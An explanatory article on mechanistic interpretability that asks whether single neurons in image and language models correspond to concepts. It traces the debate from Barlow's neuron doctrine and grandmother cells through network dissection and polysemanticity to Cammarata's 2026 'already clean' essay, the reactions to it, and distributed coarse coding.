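# Do the individual neurons of a neural network correspond to concepts and pieces of knowledge?

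## Neurons, concepts and what a match between them would require

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number. The networks behind chatbots and image generators contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and engineers don't assign any of them a role. A training procedure gradually adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can follow every neuron's arithmetic exactly, but it is much harder to see why that arithmetic lets the network recognise a cat or name the capital of France.

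If each neuron in a network stood for one concept, such as cats or France, a person could list what the network knows by examining its neurons one at a time. Researchers disagree about how far neurons correspond to concepts in this way. Some hold that single neurons stand for concepts. Others think that concepts and knowledge are spread across the whole network, or that concepts are combinations of neurons and outnumber the neurons. Still others would use causal experiments to determine what the parts of a network are, whether or not those parts are neurons. Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a match between a neuron and a concept.

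### What a neuron computes

In the simplest case a neuron's output is

h = f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers (a vector) and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The bias b is a single number, and f is a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights and bias stay fixed once training ends, but the output h changes with the input. Its value on a given input is the neuron's activation.

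Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example without a bias. The input is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and one neuron has the weights (0.34, −0.02, 1.01). The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neighbouring neuron with the weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92) gets about −3.02 from the same input, so its activation is 0. A layer is a set of such neurons that all take the same input x, and their activations form a vector with one entry per neuron. In convolutional networks that process images, a unit applies the same weights at every position in the image and outputs a map of activations. Some researchers call this unit a neuron and others a channel.

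Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers, also known as feed-forward layers, work on each token's vector separately, and their hidden units are the transformer's neurons. Every layer takes the current vector as input and adds its result back onto it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already added to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one.

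Each neuron has an output vector o, which is fixed after training. On each token, the neuron adds h times o to the residual stream, where h is its activation on that token. Only the multiple of o changes from token to token.

### Gated neurons

The formula above fits older models. Noam Shazeer proposed a set of replacements in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and one of them, SwiGLU, became the usual choice. Its neurons compute

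h = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

Each neuron now has two input vectors, a gate vector g and a second vector u, and multiplies the two values computed from them. SiLU(z) is z/(1 + e^(−z)). It is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, and in between it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. According to *ExpertWeaver* (2026), most current high-performance language models have gated layers of this general type. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use SwiGLU in particular.

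A ReLU neuron outputs zero or a positive number. A gated neuron can have a large positive or negative activation, because nothing restricts the sign of u·x. If g·x is 3, SiLU gives about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and about −5.7 when u·x is −2. The neuron adds its output vector in the first case and subtracts it in the second. SiLU is also slightly negative for negative inputs, which allows a weaker reversal. With g·x at −1, the gate gives about −0.27, and a u·x of 2 then produces −0.54. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of u and o together leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. It is therefore arbitrary which of the neuron's two directions ends up positive in training. Since the inputs that produce positive activations may have little in common with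 those that produce negative ones, it can make sense to treat each sign as a separate unit, called a neuron pole.

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the gate with a neuron whose u and o both point in the direction for "the next word is *review*", while g points in the direction for "the next word is a verb". When the model predicts a verb, this neuron strengthens any existing leaning in the residual stream towards or away from *review*. They call this conditional enrichment. Other neurons cancel what they detect. In all 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze examined, enrichment dominates in the early and middle layers, and later layers tend more towards cancellation.

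A claim that a neuron matches a concept may be about the inputs that activate the neuron or about the vector it adds, and the two can correspond to different concepts. For example, Gerstner and Schütze mention that a neuron could detect Ireland and add a vector for Dublin.

Some large models split their MLP layers into smaller networks called "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. A neuron is defined the same way in these models, but it belongs to one expert and runs only for the tokens routed to that expert.

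### In what sense the division is physical

A neuron is an entry at a known place in the computation, rather than a piece of hardware. It has its own weights, and a program can read or overwrite it without touching the others. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 text from the AI company Anthropic, describes this as lucky for researchers, who have access that neuroscientists lack: they can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and watch how the network responds to any input.

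Silencing a unit is called ablation. Zero ablation sets the unit's activation to 0, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset. Mean ablation is often safer because the unit may hardly ever take the value 0, so setting it to 0 may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Steering means raising or lowering chosen activations, or adding a vector, to change the output. Feucht and Bau describe examples of both ablation and steering in image networks. Removing one "snow" unit from a scene classifier reduced its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Removing twenty "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches removed more than half of the tree pixels. Switching on "door" units made the generator draw extra doors, but only where a door could plausibly be, and not in the sky.

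Neurons are parts of a network in the sense that they can be removed one at a time, but that does not make them meaningful parts. Pages can also be torn out of a novel one at a time, even though the plot is not divided by page.

### Concepts and facts, activations and weights

A concept is a category or property that people use to sort things and reason about them, such as "dog" or "plural". Philosophers have never settled what concepts are. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets that question aside and focuses on what people can do when they have a concept. Someone who has the concept of a metro can fairly reliably recognize metros in both Munich and London. Someone who has the concept of addition can use it to correctly solve sums she has never seen before. People can also have a concept only to some degree. For example, a child may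 add positive numbers well but fail on negative ones.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, draws on an old distinction in the philosophy of language between a concept's extension and its meaning. The extension is the collection of things that fall under the concept. The meaning includes how the concept relates to others, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Researchers mostly find out what a neuron responds to by showing it examples, which cover only part of the extension. A unit that is active on every picture of an airplane may be tracking airplanes, or it may be tracking shiny tubes with horizontal bars.

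A network may also represent a property for which the observer has no word. Researchers call any property the network represents a feature, whether or not it matches a human concept. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines someone with little knowledge of physics studying a part of a model that tracks entropy. The part becomes more active when a system warms up and also when two separate gases mix. Because the observer doesn't know about entropy, they conclude that the part responds to two unrelated things rather than one.

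A fact is a relation between concepts, as in "Austin is the capital of Texas." A network could have a single neuron for Texas and still store this fact in many different places, so evidence that neurons correspond to concepts does not automatically show that they correspond to facts.

This difference goes along with one between activations and weights. Activations are what the network represents at the moment, and they are replaced at the next input, while weights are what it has stored. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, something in its activations may stand for Texas, but the association between Texas and Austin has to be in the weights all along. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied questions of this form in the model Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons that carry intermediate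 steps, such as the one from a city to its state, and changed the model's answers by steering them. A neuron has both an activation and weights, the vectors g, u and o. For a neuron to store a fact in the plainest sense, its input weights would have to pick out the subject and its output vector would have to favour the answer, as in the Ireland and Dublin case.

### A two-part test

Freiesleben complains that researchers in machine learning rarely make clear what they mean when they credit part of a network with a concept, and he offers a definition. A part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

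- Coactivation: the part is active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes what the concept does in the prediction.

For addition, this means that the part is active whenever the network adds, and that without it the network fails at common sums it used to get right. A "part" may be a neuron, a weight, a layer or a combination of these, so the test is not biased towards neurons.

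A neuron can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. It might be active on every picture of a cat because it responds to sofas, where cats tend to appear. The network might not use that neuron to recognize cats, in which case removing it would not affect how the network classifies them. Conversely, a neuron that keeps the whole layer's activations in a workable range might be necessary for recognizing cats and everything else.

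Both conditions are also matters of degree, so whether a unit meets them depends heavily on where a researcher sets the threshold. One measure of coactivation for image networks compares the region of a picture where a unit is most active with the region where a person has marked the concept, dividing their overlap by their combined area. Freiesleben objects that a well-known 2017 study counted a unit as a detector if it scored 0.04 or more, and that its best examples reached only about 0.3. He concludes that single units do not represent human concepts, though most of his evidence comes from image classifiers of the 2010s.

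As written, the test is a bit too easy for large parts of a network to pass. The whole network is active for every cat, and removing it ends the recognition of cats, so it passes the test for cats and for every other concept it handles. For a single neuron to match a concept, the neuron should also be inactive when the concept is absent, and removing it should leave other concepts mostly intact. The test can also be too hard for small parts to pass. If five neurons do the same job and any four of them are enough, removing one has no effect, even though each of them carries the concept.

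### The possible matches

Neurons and concepts can correspond in four ways. Each bracket in the table lists the activations of a few neurons when the network is shown a cat or a car.

| Match | Cat | Car | Effect of zeroing the first neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, one concept | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Cat disappears, car is untouched |
| Many neurons, one concept | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | Cat is weaker, car is untouched |
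| One neuron, many concepts | (1) | (1) | Both disappear |
| Many neurons, many concepts | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | Both are weaker |

Only a one-to-one match, called a local representation, would let someone read the network neuron by neuron and remove a concept by removing a neuron. If many neurons match one concept, the reader has to find the whole group, but each neuron in it still means something on its own. A strict match of one neuron to many concepts is of little use to the network, because if the same neuron is active for cats and cars and nothing else differs, later layers cannot distinguish the two. Räz reports that researchers have found a neuron that responds to both. When a network with such a neuron still distinguishes cats from cars, other neurons must carry the difference. Real cases of neurons with several concepts are therefore mostly many-to-many.

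People often confuse "distributed" and "polysemantic", two terms for departures from a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts. In a distributed code, each thing is represented by a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of thing, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one kind. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrates the difference with an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Suppose a network must represent coloured shapes, with four colours and four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for each combination. Another code uses four neurons for the colours and four for the shapes, and represents a red square by activating the "red" and "square" neurons. This second code is distributed, because every object is a pattern over two neurons and the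 "red" neuron takes part in the patterns of all red objects. But none of its neurons is polysemantic, because each responds to only one colour or one shape.

A third code numbers the sixteen combinations in binary and needs only four neurons. Each neuron is then active for eight combinations that may have nothing in common. This code is both distributed and polysemantic. It is also hard to use, because most single colours or shapes cannot be picked out by any weighted sum of the four neurons.

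Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on how finely we divide concepts. A neuron active for cats, dogs and horses can be described as responding to three concepts or to one, "animal". Feucht and Bau relay a related concern that where a small model has one feature for text in capitals, a larger model might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet. Someone who looks only for "capitals" in the larger model would find several partial matches and might wrongly conclude that the concept is distributed across neurons. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) reports that language models reuse particular combinations of neurons across related features. This sharing is many-to-many but orderly, unlike the mixing in a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

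### The same code, rotated

Neurons can look mixed even when a code has as many neurons as concepts and keeps the concepts distinct. In the one-to-one code from the table, cat is (1, 0) and car is (0, 1), which can be drawn as two arrows at right angles, one along each axis. Turning both arrows 45 degrees counterclockwise moves cat to (0.71, 0.71) and car to (−0.71, 0.71), rounded to two decimals.

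The first neuron now goes up for cats and down for cars, and the second goes up for both. Someone who inspects them one at a time will call both polysemantic, but no information is missing. The sum 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ is 1 for a cat and 0 for a car, and −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a car. Any later layer can compute such sums, because its neurons start by taking weighted sums of their inputs.

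Ablation also gives unclear results here. Setting the first neuron to zero turns both cat and car into (0, 0.71), so the network can no longer tell them apart. Setting the second to zero leaves them distinct but lowers the correct sum for each from 1 to 0.5. Neither neuron cleanly passes the two-part test for "cat", but the cat direction does. Subtracting the part of the activations that lies along (0.71, 0.71) removes the activation for cat and leaves the activation for car unchanged.

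Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", since the geometry is unchanged and only the axes have moved. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives it as one way neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Rotating back perfectly recovers two concepts in two dimensions, but if a third concept were added to the same two dimensions, no rotation could give each concept its own axis.

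A basis is a set of axes for writing down vectors. The neuron basis has one axis per neuron, and *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) describes each neuron as the vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Whether anything favors these axes over rotated ones depends on what the network does next with the numbers. If the layer applies ReLU to each neuron, the original code is unchanged, because it has no negative entries. In the rotated code, car changes from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71). A picture with both a cat and a car, which should give the sum of the two arrows, gives (0, 1.41), and so does a picture with a car at double strength. After ReLU, these two pictures can therefore no longer be told apart in the rotated code, though they still can be in the original.

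A basis is privileged when the architecture treats its axes differently from other directions in this way. Gated neurons do not cut off negative values as ReLU does, but each gate multiplies only its own neuron's entry, so their axes are also privileged. Layers read from the residual stream and write to it through weighted sums, however, so if one rotated the whole stream and rotated every weight matrix to compensate, the model would behave identically. In theory the stream's coordinates should therefore have no special meaning, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that a few of them stand out in practice, and tentatively attribute this to the training algorithm.

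For this reason Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word "neuron" only for the axes of a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask whether single axes match features only in such a basis, and even there the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee it. Arora and colleagues observe that earlier comparisons between neurons and other units often took their "neurons" from an MLP layer's output, after the output vectors have mixed the activations together. Those coordinates are not a privileged basis, so a failure to find concepts in them is weak evidence about the neurons one step earlier.

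## The view that single neurons stand for concepts

The idea that a single neuron can stand for a concept comes from the study of brains. In the 1950s physiologists recorded from individual cells in the frog's retina and found some that fired when a small object, such as a fly, moved through one part of the frog's view. Horace Barlow, a British physiologist who had made some of these recordings, used work of this kind to build a general theory, which he called a neuron doctrine, in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972). Barlow held that each high-level neuron stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word describes, and that there are very many of these neurons but only a few are active at any moment. In his theory, faster firing means greater certainty that the pattern is present.

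Barlow thought that a scene, such as a cat asleep on a car, would activate a handful of cells, much as a short sentence uses a few words from a large vocabulary. Because the cells combine, the brain doesn't need a separate one for every possible scene.

The better-known name for the idea, "grandmother cell", began as a joke. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students about a fictional surgeon who removed every cell in a patient's brain that stood for the patient's mother. The patient could no longer think of her, and the surgeon moved on to grandmother cells. The name became a term of ridicule because it seemed absurd that losing one cell could make someone forget their grandmother. But Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells, so many neurons stood for one concept in the original story.

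Quian Quiroga and colleagues found something close to such cells in *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2005). They studied eight people with epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The researchers showed each patient a wide range of pictures, then several new pictures of whatever had made a cell fire. One cell fired at different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all at other faces, animals or buildings. Another fired at photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. A face and a written name share no shape or colour, so this cell seemed to respond to the person's identity.

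The same group argued against calling these grandmother cells in *Sparse but Not "Grandmother-Cell" Coding in the Medial Temporal Lobe* (2008). An adult recognizes perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, and the researchers had shown each patient about a hundred. If each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been extremely lucky to include it in that hundred. They estimated that a typical cell responds to between 50 and 150 things. The Aniston cell also did not respond when Aniston appeared beside Brad Pitt, which would be surprising if the cell stood for Aniston.

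### Blending as a reason for selective neurons

Recordings show that selective neurons exist but not why a brain or a network would have them. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers has suggested that they avoid ambiguity. If each thing is represented by a pattern over many shared neurons, two patterns that are active at once add together, and their sum may be the same as that of a different pair.

| Active | Distributed code | Local code |
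|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Car | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Boat | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Cat and car | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Dog and boat | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

In the distributed code, each thing has its own pattern when it appears alone, but a cat with a car gives the same activations as a dog with a boat. The local code keeps the two pairs distinct. Psychologists call this confusion of pairs the superposition catastrophe. "Superposition" here means the blending of patterns active at the same time, not the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions.

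Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis tested the argument in *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations in Order to Overcome the Superposition Catastrophe* (2014). They used a recurrent network, which has a kind of short-term memory because it feeds its hidden activations back into itself at the next step. The network read words and then had to reproduce them from memory. Some versions had to hold only one word at a time, while others had to hold several in the same hidden units. In the networks that had to hold several words, many units responded only to one particular letter or word, and the more things a network had to hold at once, the more of these units it developed. The training procedure did not explicitly require selective units.

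This is good evidence that having to represent several things at once can lead a network to develop local codes, but weaker evidence that large networks must have them. Some distributed codes keep concepts separable even when they appear together. The rotated code for cats and cars spreads both concepts over two neurons, but weighted sums can still recover both from a picture that contains both, as long as no ReLU intervenes. A large layer in which few things are active at once can also keep overlapping patterns apart more easily than the small networks of 2014 could. The argument therefore favours selective neurons where things often occur together and the layer has few neurons with which to keep their patterns apart.

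### How network dissection names a unit

By the mid-2010s, researchers could look for selective units in networks that had learned from millions of photographs. The early studies inspected units by eye. Bau and colleagues (2017) replaced the eye with a measurement in *Network Dissection*. It works on the activation maps of units in image networks:

1. Take a large set of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled regions. Bau and colleagues used about 60,000 pictures and about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.
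2. Run all the pictures through the network and record the unit's activation map for each.
3. Choose a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the whole set.
4. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the places above the threshold. This gives a mask M.
5. For each concept, compare M with the labelled regions L by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together, |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, pooled over the pictures.
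6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues matched many units to named concepts, but fewer when they rotated the layer's axes. The network had not been trained to recognize some of these concepts. Räz gives the example of a network that learned to sort pictures into scenes, such as "airfield" and "hangar", and developed a unit for airplanes. This is one of the better arguments for the view, because a person would also look for airplanes to tell an airfield from a meadow, and the network learned to detect them without airplane labels.

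However, network dissection can only choose among the concepts on its list. If a unit tracks something that no one has labelled, the method will either leave the unit unnamed or name it after the closest concept on the list. Räz compares this to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best available explanation may still be false, because the true one may not be among those considered.

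Freiesleben objects that these scores are low. If a unit's mask and a concept's regions are equally large, a score of 0.04 means that they share about 8% of their area. Even the best scores he cites, about 0.3, mean that they share only about 46%, so more than half of the area where such a unit is most active would lie outside the concept it is named after.

The low score is partly due to the method, though, because the mask always covers 0.5% of positions. If sky covered 10% of them, a unit that marked only sky could score no higher than 0.05. A score of 0.04 is also well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the positions would share about 0.5% of their area, and a score of 0.04 requires them to share about 8%. A named unit therefore does prefer its concept, often strongly. But Freiesleben is right that a preference is less than a match. A unit labeled "airplane"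 is often inactive on some airplanes or active on other things.

### The sentiment neuron and the Spider-Man neuron

Two later finds looked more like the cells in the epilepsy patients. Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever, then at OpenAI, described the first in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit tracked whether the review so far was favourable. On a standard set of film reviews, a cut-off on this unit's value classified 92.3% correctly as positive or negative, while a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.9%. When the researchers held the unit at a high or low value while the network generated text, the reviews came out positive or negative accordingly.

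In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and found that accuracy hardly changed. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron alone. The neuron carried the concept, but so did many others, so silencing it would not have hidden sentiment from a classifier.

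The second find came from CLIP, an OpenAI network that learns to match pictures with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described a CLIP neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. They compared it to the Halle Berry cell. Other neurons responded to particular emotions, regions of the world or famous people across photographs, drawings and text. Because CLIP mixes words and images in this way, it classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

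Goh and colleagues also reported neurons that seemed to make no sense, such as one that responded to both cats and cars. Such neurons were the main reason researchers turned away from interpreting networks one neuron at a time. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give two other reasons: networks seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, and to spread facts over many neurons.

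### Cammarata's case that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata wrote the strongest recent defence of single neurons, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), after helping to make the case against them. At OpenAI he worked on *Zoom In* (2020), which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and on the paper about CLIP. He is now at Goodfire, a startup that studies the insides of AI models. In the essay, which is about 26,000 words long, he argues that he and others had misread their main examples. He presents the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

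Cammarata's argument depends on why several things share a neuron. The usual explanation is that a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated things in the same one because they rarely interfere with each other. If so, the combinations are nearly arbitrary, and a researcher learns nothing from them and has to untangle the network with a second model before studying it. Cammarata thinks that things mostly share a neuron because they are related, in ways that people overlooked. He therefore uses "clean" to mean that a neuron's jobs belong together and that a person can find out how, even if the neuron has several jobs.

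**The cat-and-car neuron** is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Much of what researchers believed about it came from feature visualization, in which a program starts from noise and adjusts a picture step by step until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), describes how Cammarata's team repeated the visualization with two changes. They forced the program to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce, and they looked for what lowers the neuron's activation as well as what raises it.

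With those changes the neuron looks like a detector of V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces activate it, and so do flames, the tapering fronts of cars and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, lower the neuron's weighted sum, but its output stays at zero because InceptionV1 uses ReLU. On this account, the earlier pictures had whiskers and fur because cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs that the program drifted towards them. Räz had warned in 2023 that feature visualization could get stuck in this way and that its settings could introduce artifacts.

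A determined reader can probably find something in common between any two things. Cats and cars, for example, also both have fronts and both appear in streets. The V-shape reading has more support because it also covers flames and fireboats, which weren't considered when the puzzle was about cats and cars. A stricter test would show the network many V shapes and many cats without a visible V, and count how often the reading wrongly predicts the neuron's response.

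**The car-to-dog circuit.** In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues showed a car detector whose output went to a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" in a combination of neurons that also had other functions, and that later layers could recover it. It was the only circuit of this kind that they showed, and Cammarata writes that he never saw another. He now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, such as the front of a car or a dog looking into the lens. They then pass the signal to neurons for cars and neurons for dogs. If this is right, "dog" was the wrong name, and the circuit shows neurons for one general property feeding neurons for several specific ones.

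Some neurons respond to things with no single property in common. Cammarata proposes that they develop through what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron in training comes to respond to things related to what it already detects, and then to things related to those. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 雷峰网 relays a longer example from an image model, in which a neuron first responded to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, then to round things and dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli.

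Someone who sees only the finished neuron may reasonably think its combination of rapeseed and broccoli is random. A chain of small steps can connect almost any two things, so calling them "related" means little unless somebody has watched the steps happen. Cammarata says he has followed neurons through training and the pattern holds wherever he has looked. Even then, the history explains only how the neuron became mixed, and it is still mixed. Silencing the "iy" neuron to remove a spelling pattern would also interfere with "do it yourself".

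Whether a neuron seems to stand for one concept also depends on how finely one examines it. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and the steam engines of the period. An automated tool reported that the neuron also had unrelated functions, but many of these were places where the next word was "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the text before each word. Cammarata estimates that about nine in ten neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, but he warns that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

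If networks mix unrelated things when they run out of neurons, removing neurons should produce more mixing. Cammarata tested this on one layer of InceptionV1 that signals cannot bypass. According to 雷峰网, he cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but each covered a broader range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the simplest version of the packing explanation. It is a weaker test of the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which a network packs features together only when each of them is rare. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so under that version too, a small layer might keep a few broad features and drop the rest.

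Shone and Dunlap defend the single-neuron view by looking at what a neuron adds to the output rather than what activates it. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, they found a neuron that is active on a question about password-cracking software and on a question about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John" to the output, once for the program John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention "John".

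### Reactions to the essay

The essay had an unusually wide audience for a text about neurons. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". The excitement was mostly about safety, because people who could read a model's neurons might see why it breaks its rules and stop it.

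Several researchers were much less enthusiastic when MIT Technology Review asked them about the essay for its report of 19 October 2026, *"We Were Looking at It Wrong"*. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest that summarized the report, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that, in his view, the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

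Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's nine in ten contradict each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the neurons for which a person can say what the neuron does. Hilton's figure is for how much of the model's working anyone understands, which also requires knowing how the neurons together produce an answer.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gives some support to Potts's complaint that the problems stay as hard as before. It reports how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, though they are a smaller share of its total. So even if every neuron had a perfect label, following a single prediction would require putting together far more labels in a large model than in a small one. In *Datasets Determine the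 Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the Goodfire work and expects at least part of it to carry over to commercial models with unpublished designs, but regrets that outsiders cannot tell whether its methods apply to them.

The criticism that the essay was only a hunch is weaker now than it was in October, because Goodfire published a technical companion on 10 November: Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, with Cammarata among its five authors. They had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

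That is much better than a hunch, but comparison with random text is an easy test. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally active for tornadoes too. The description "Colorado" would be right nearly every time but would leave out the neuron's response to tornadoes.

Tigges and colleagues also claim less than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic", so they do not hold that every neuron means one thing. They claim that a neuron's strong activations serve a small number of functions, which a short description can cover, whereas Barlow likened neurons to words. They identify these functions by tracing which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, and they treat whether the activating texts share a meaning as secondary. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata thinks some readers have taken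 his claims too far, and that he considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

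## The view that concepts and knowledge are spread across the network

In the 1980s, many connectionists doubted that each concept had its own neuron. Connectionism is a movement that hopes to explain intellectual abilities with artificial neural networks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Connectionism*). Its best-known text is *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection by Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) and their research group.

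In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) argue that a network works better when it represents each thing as a pattern over many neurons. They accept that using one neuron per thing is simplest and easiest to understand, but learning a new concept then requires a spare neuron that already has suitable connections. In a collection of a million neurons, each with random connections to ten thousand others, the chance that even one neuron connects to all of a given six is about one in a million. The one-neuron scheme also has trouble with combinations of concepts. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether we have a neuron for a big yellow Volkswagen and, if so, whether the brain reserves it beforehand.

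A new pattern needs no spare neuron. The network only has to adjust many weights slightly until the pattern becomes stable.

Hinton and colleagues also expected a brain or a large network to have separate modules for very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures. In their view, the patterns are spread over the neurons inside a module, not over the whole system.

### Coarse coding

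Hinton and colleagues showed that a network can often record something more precisely with broadly tuned neurons than with narrowly tuned ones. They call this use of broadly tuned neurons coarse coding.

Suppose a network has 36 neurons to record the position of a dot on a square board 6 cm wide. The board wraps around, so a dot that leaves on the right comes back on the left, which avoids special cases at the edges. With narrow tuning, each neuron covers its own 1 cm square and is active when the dot is inside it, so the network can distinguish 36 positions.

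If each neuron instead covers a 2 cm square, nine fill the board, so 36 neurons make four complete layers. The second layer is shifted 0.5 cm up and 0.5 cm to the right of the first, the third layer 1 cm in each direction, and the fourth 1.5 cm. The dot always activates four neurons, one per layer. As it moves right or up, it crosses a border in one of the layers every half centimetre, so the network can now distinguish 12 × 12 = 144 positions. Although each neuron covers four times as much area as before, the combination of active neurons locates the dot within an area a quarter of the previous size.

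For n neurons that each cover a region of radius r in a space of k dimensions, Hinton and colleagues derive

accuracy ∝ n r^(k−1)

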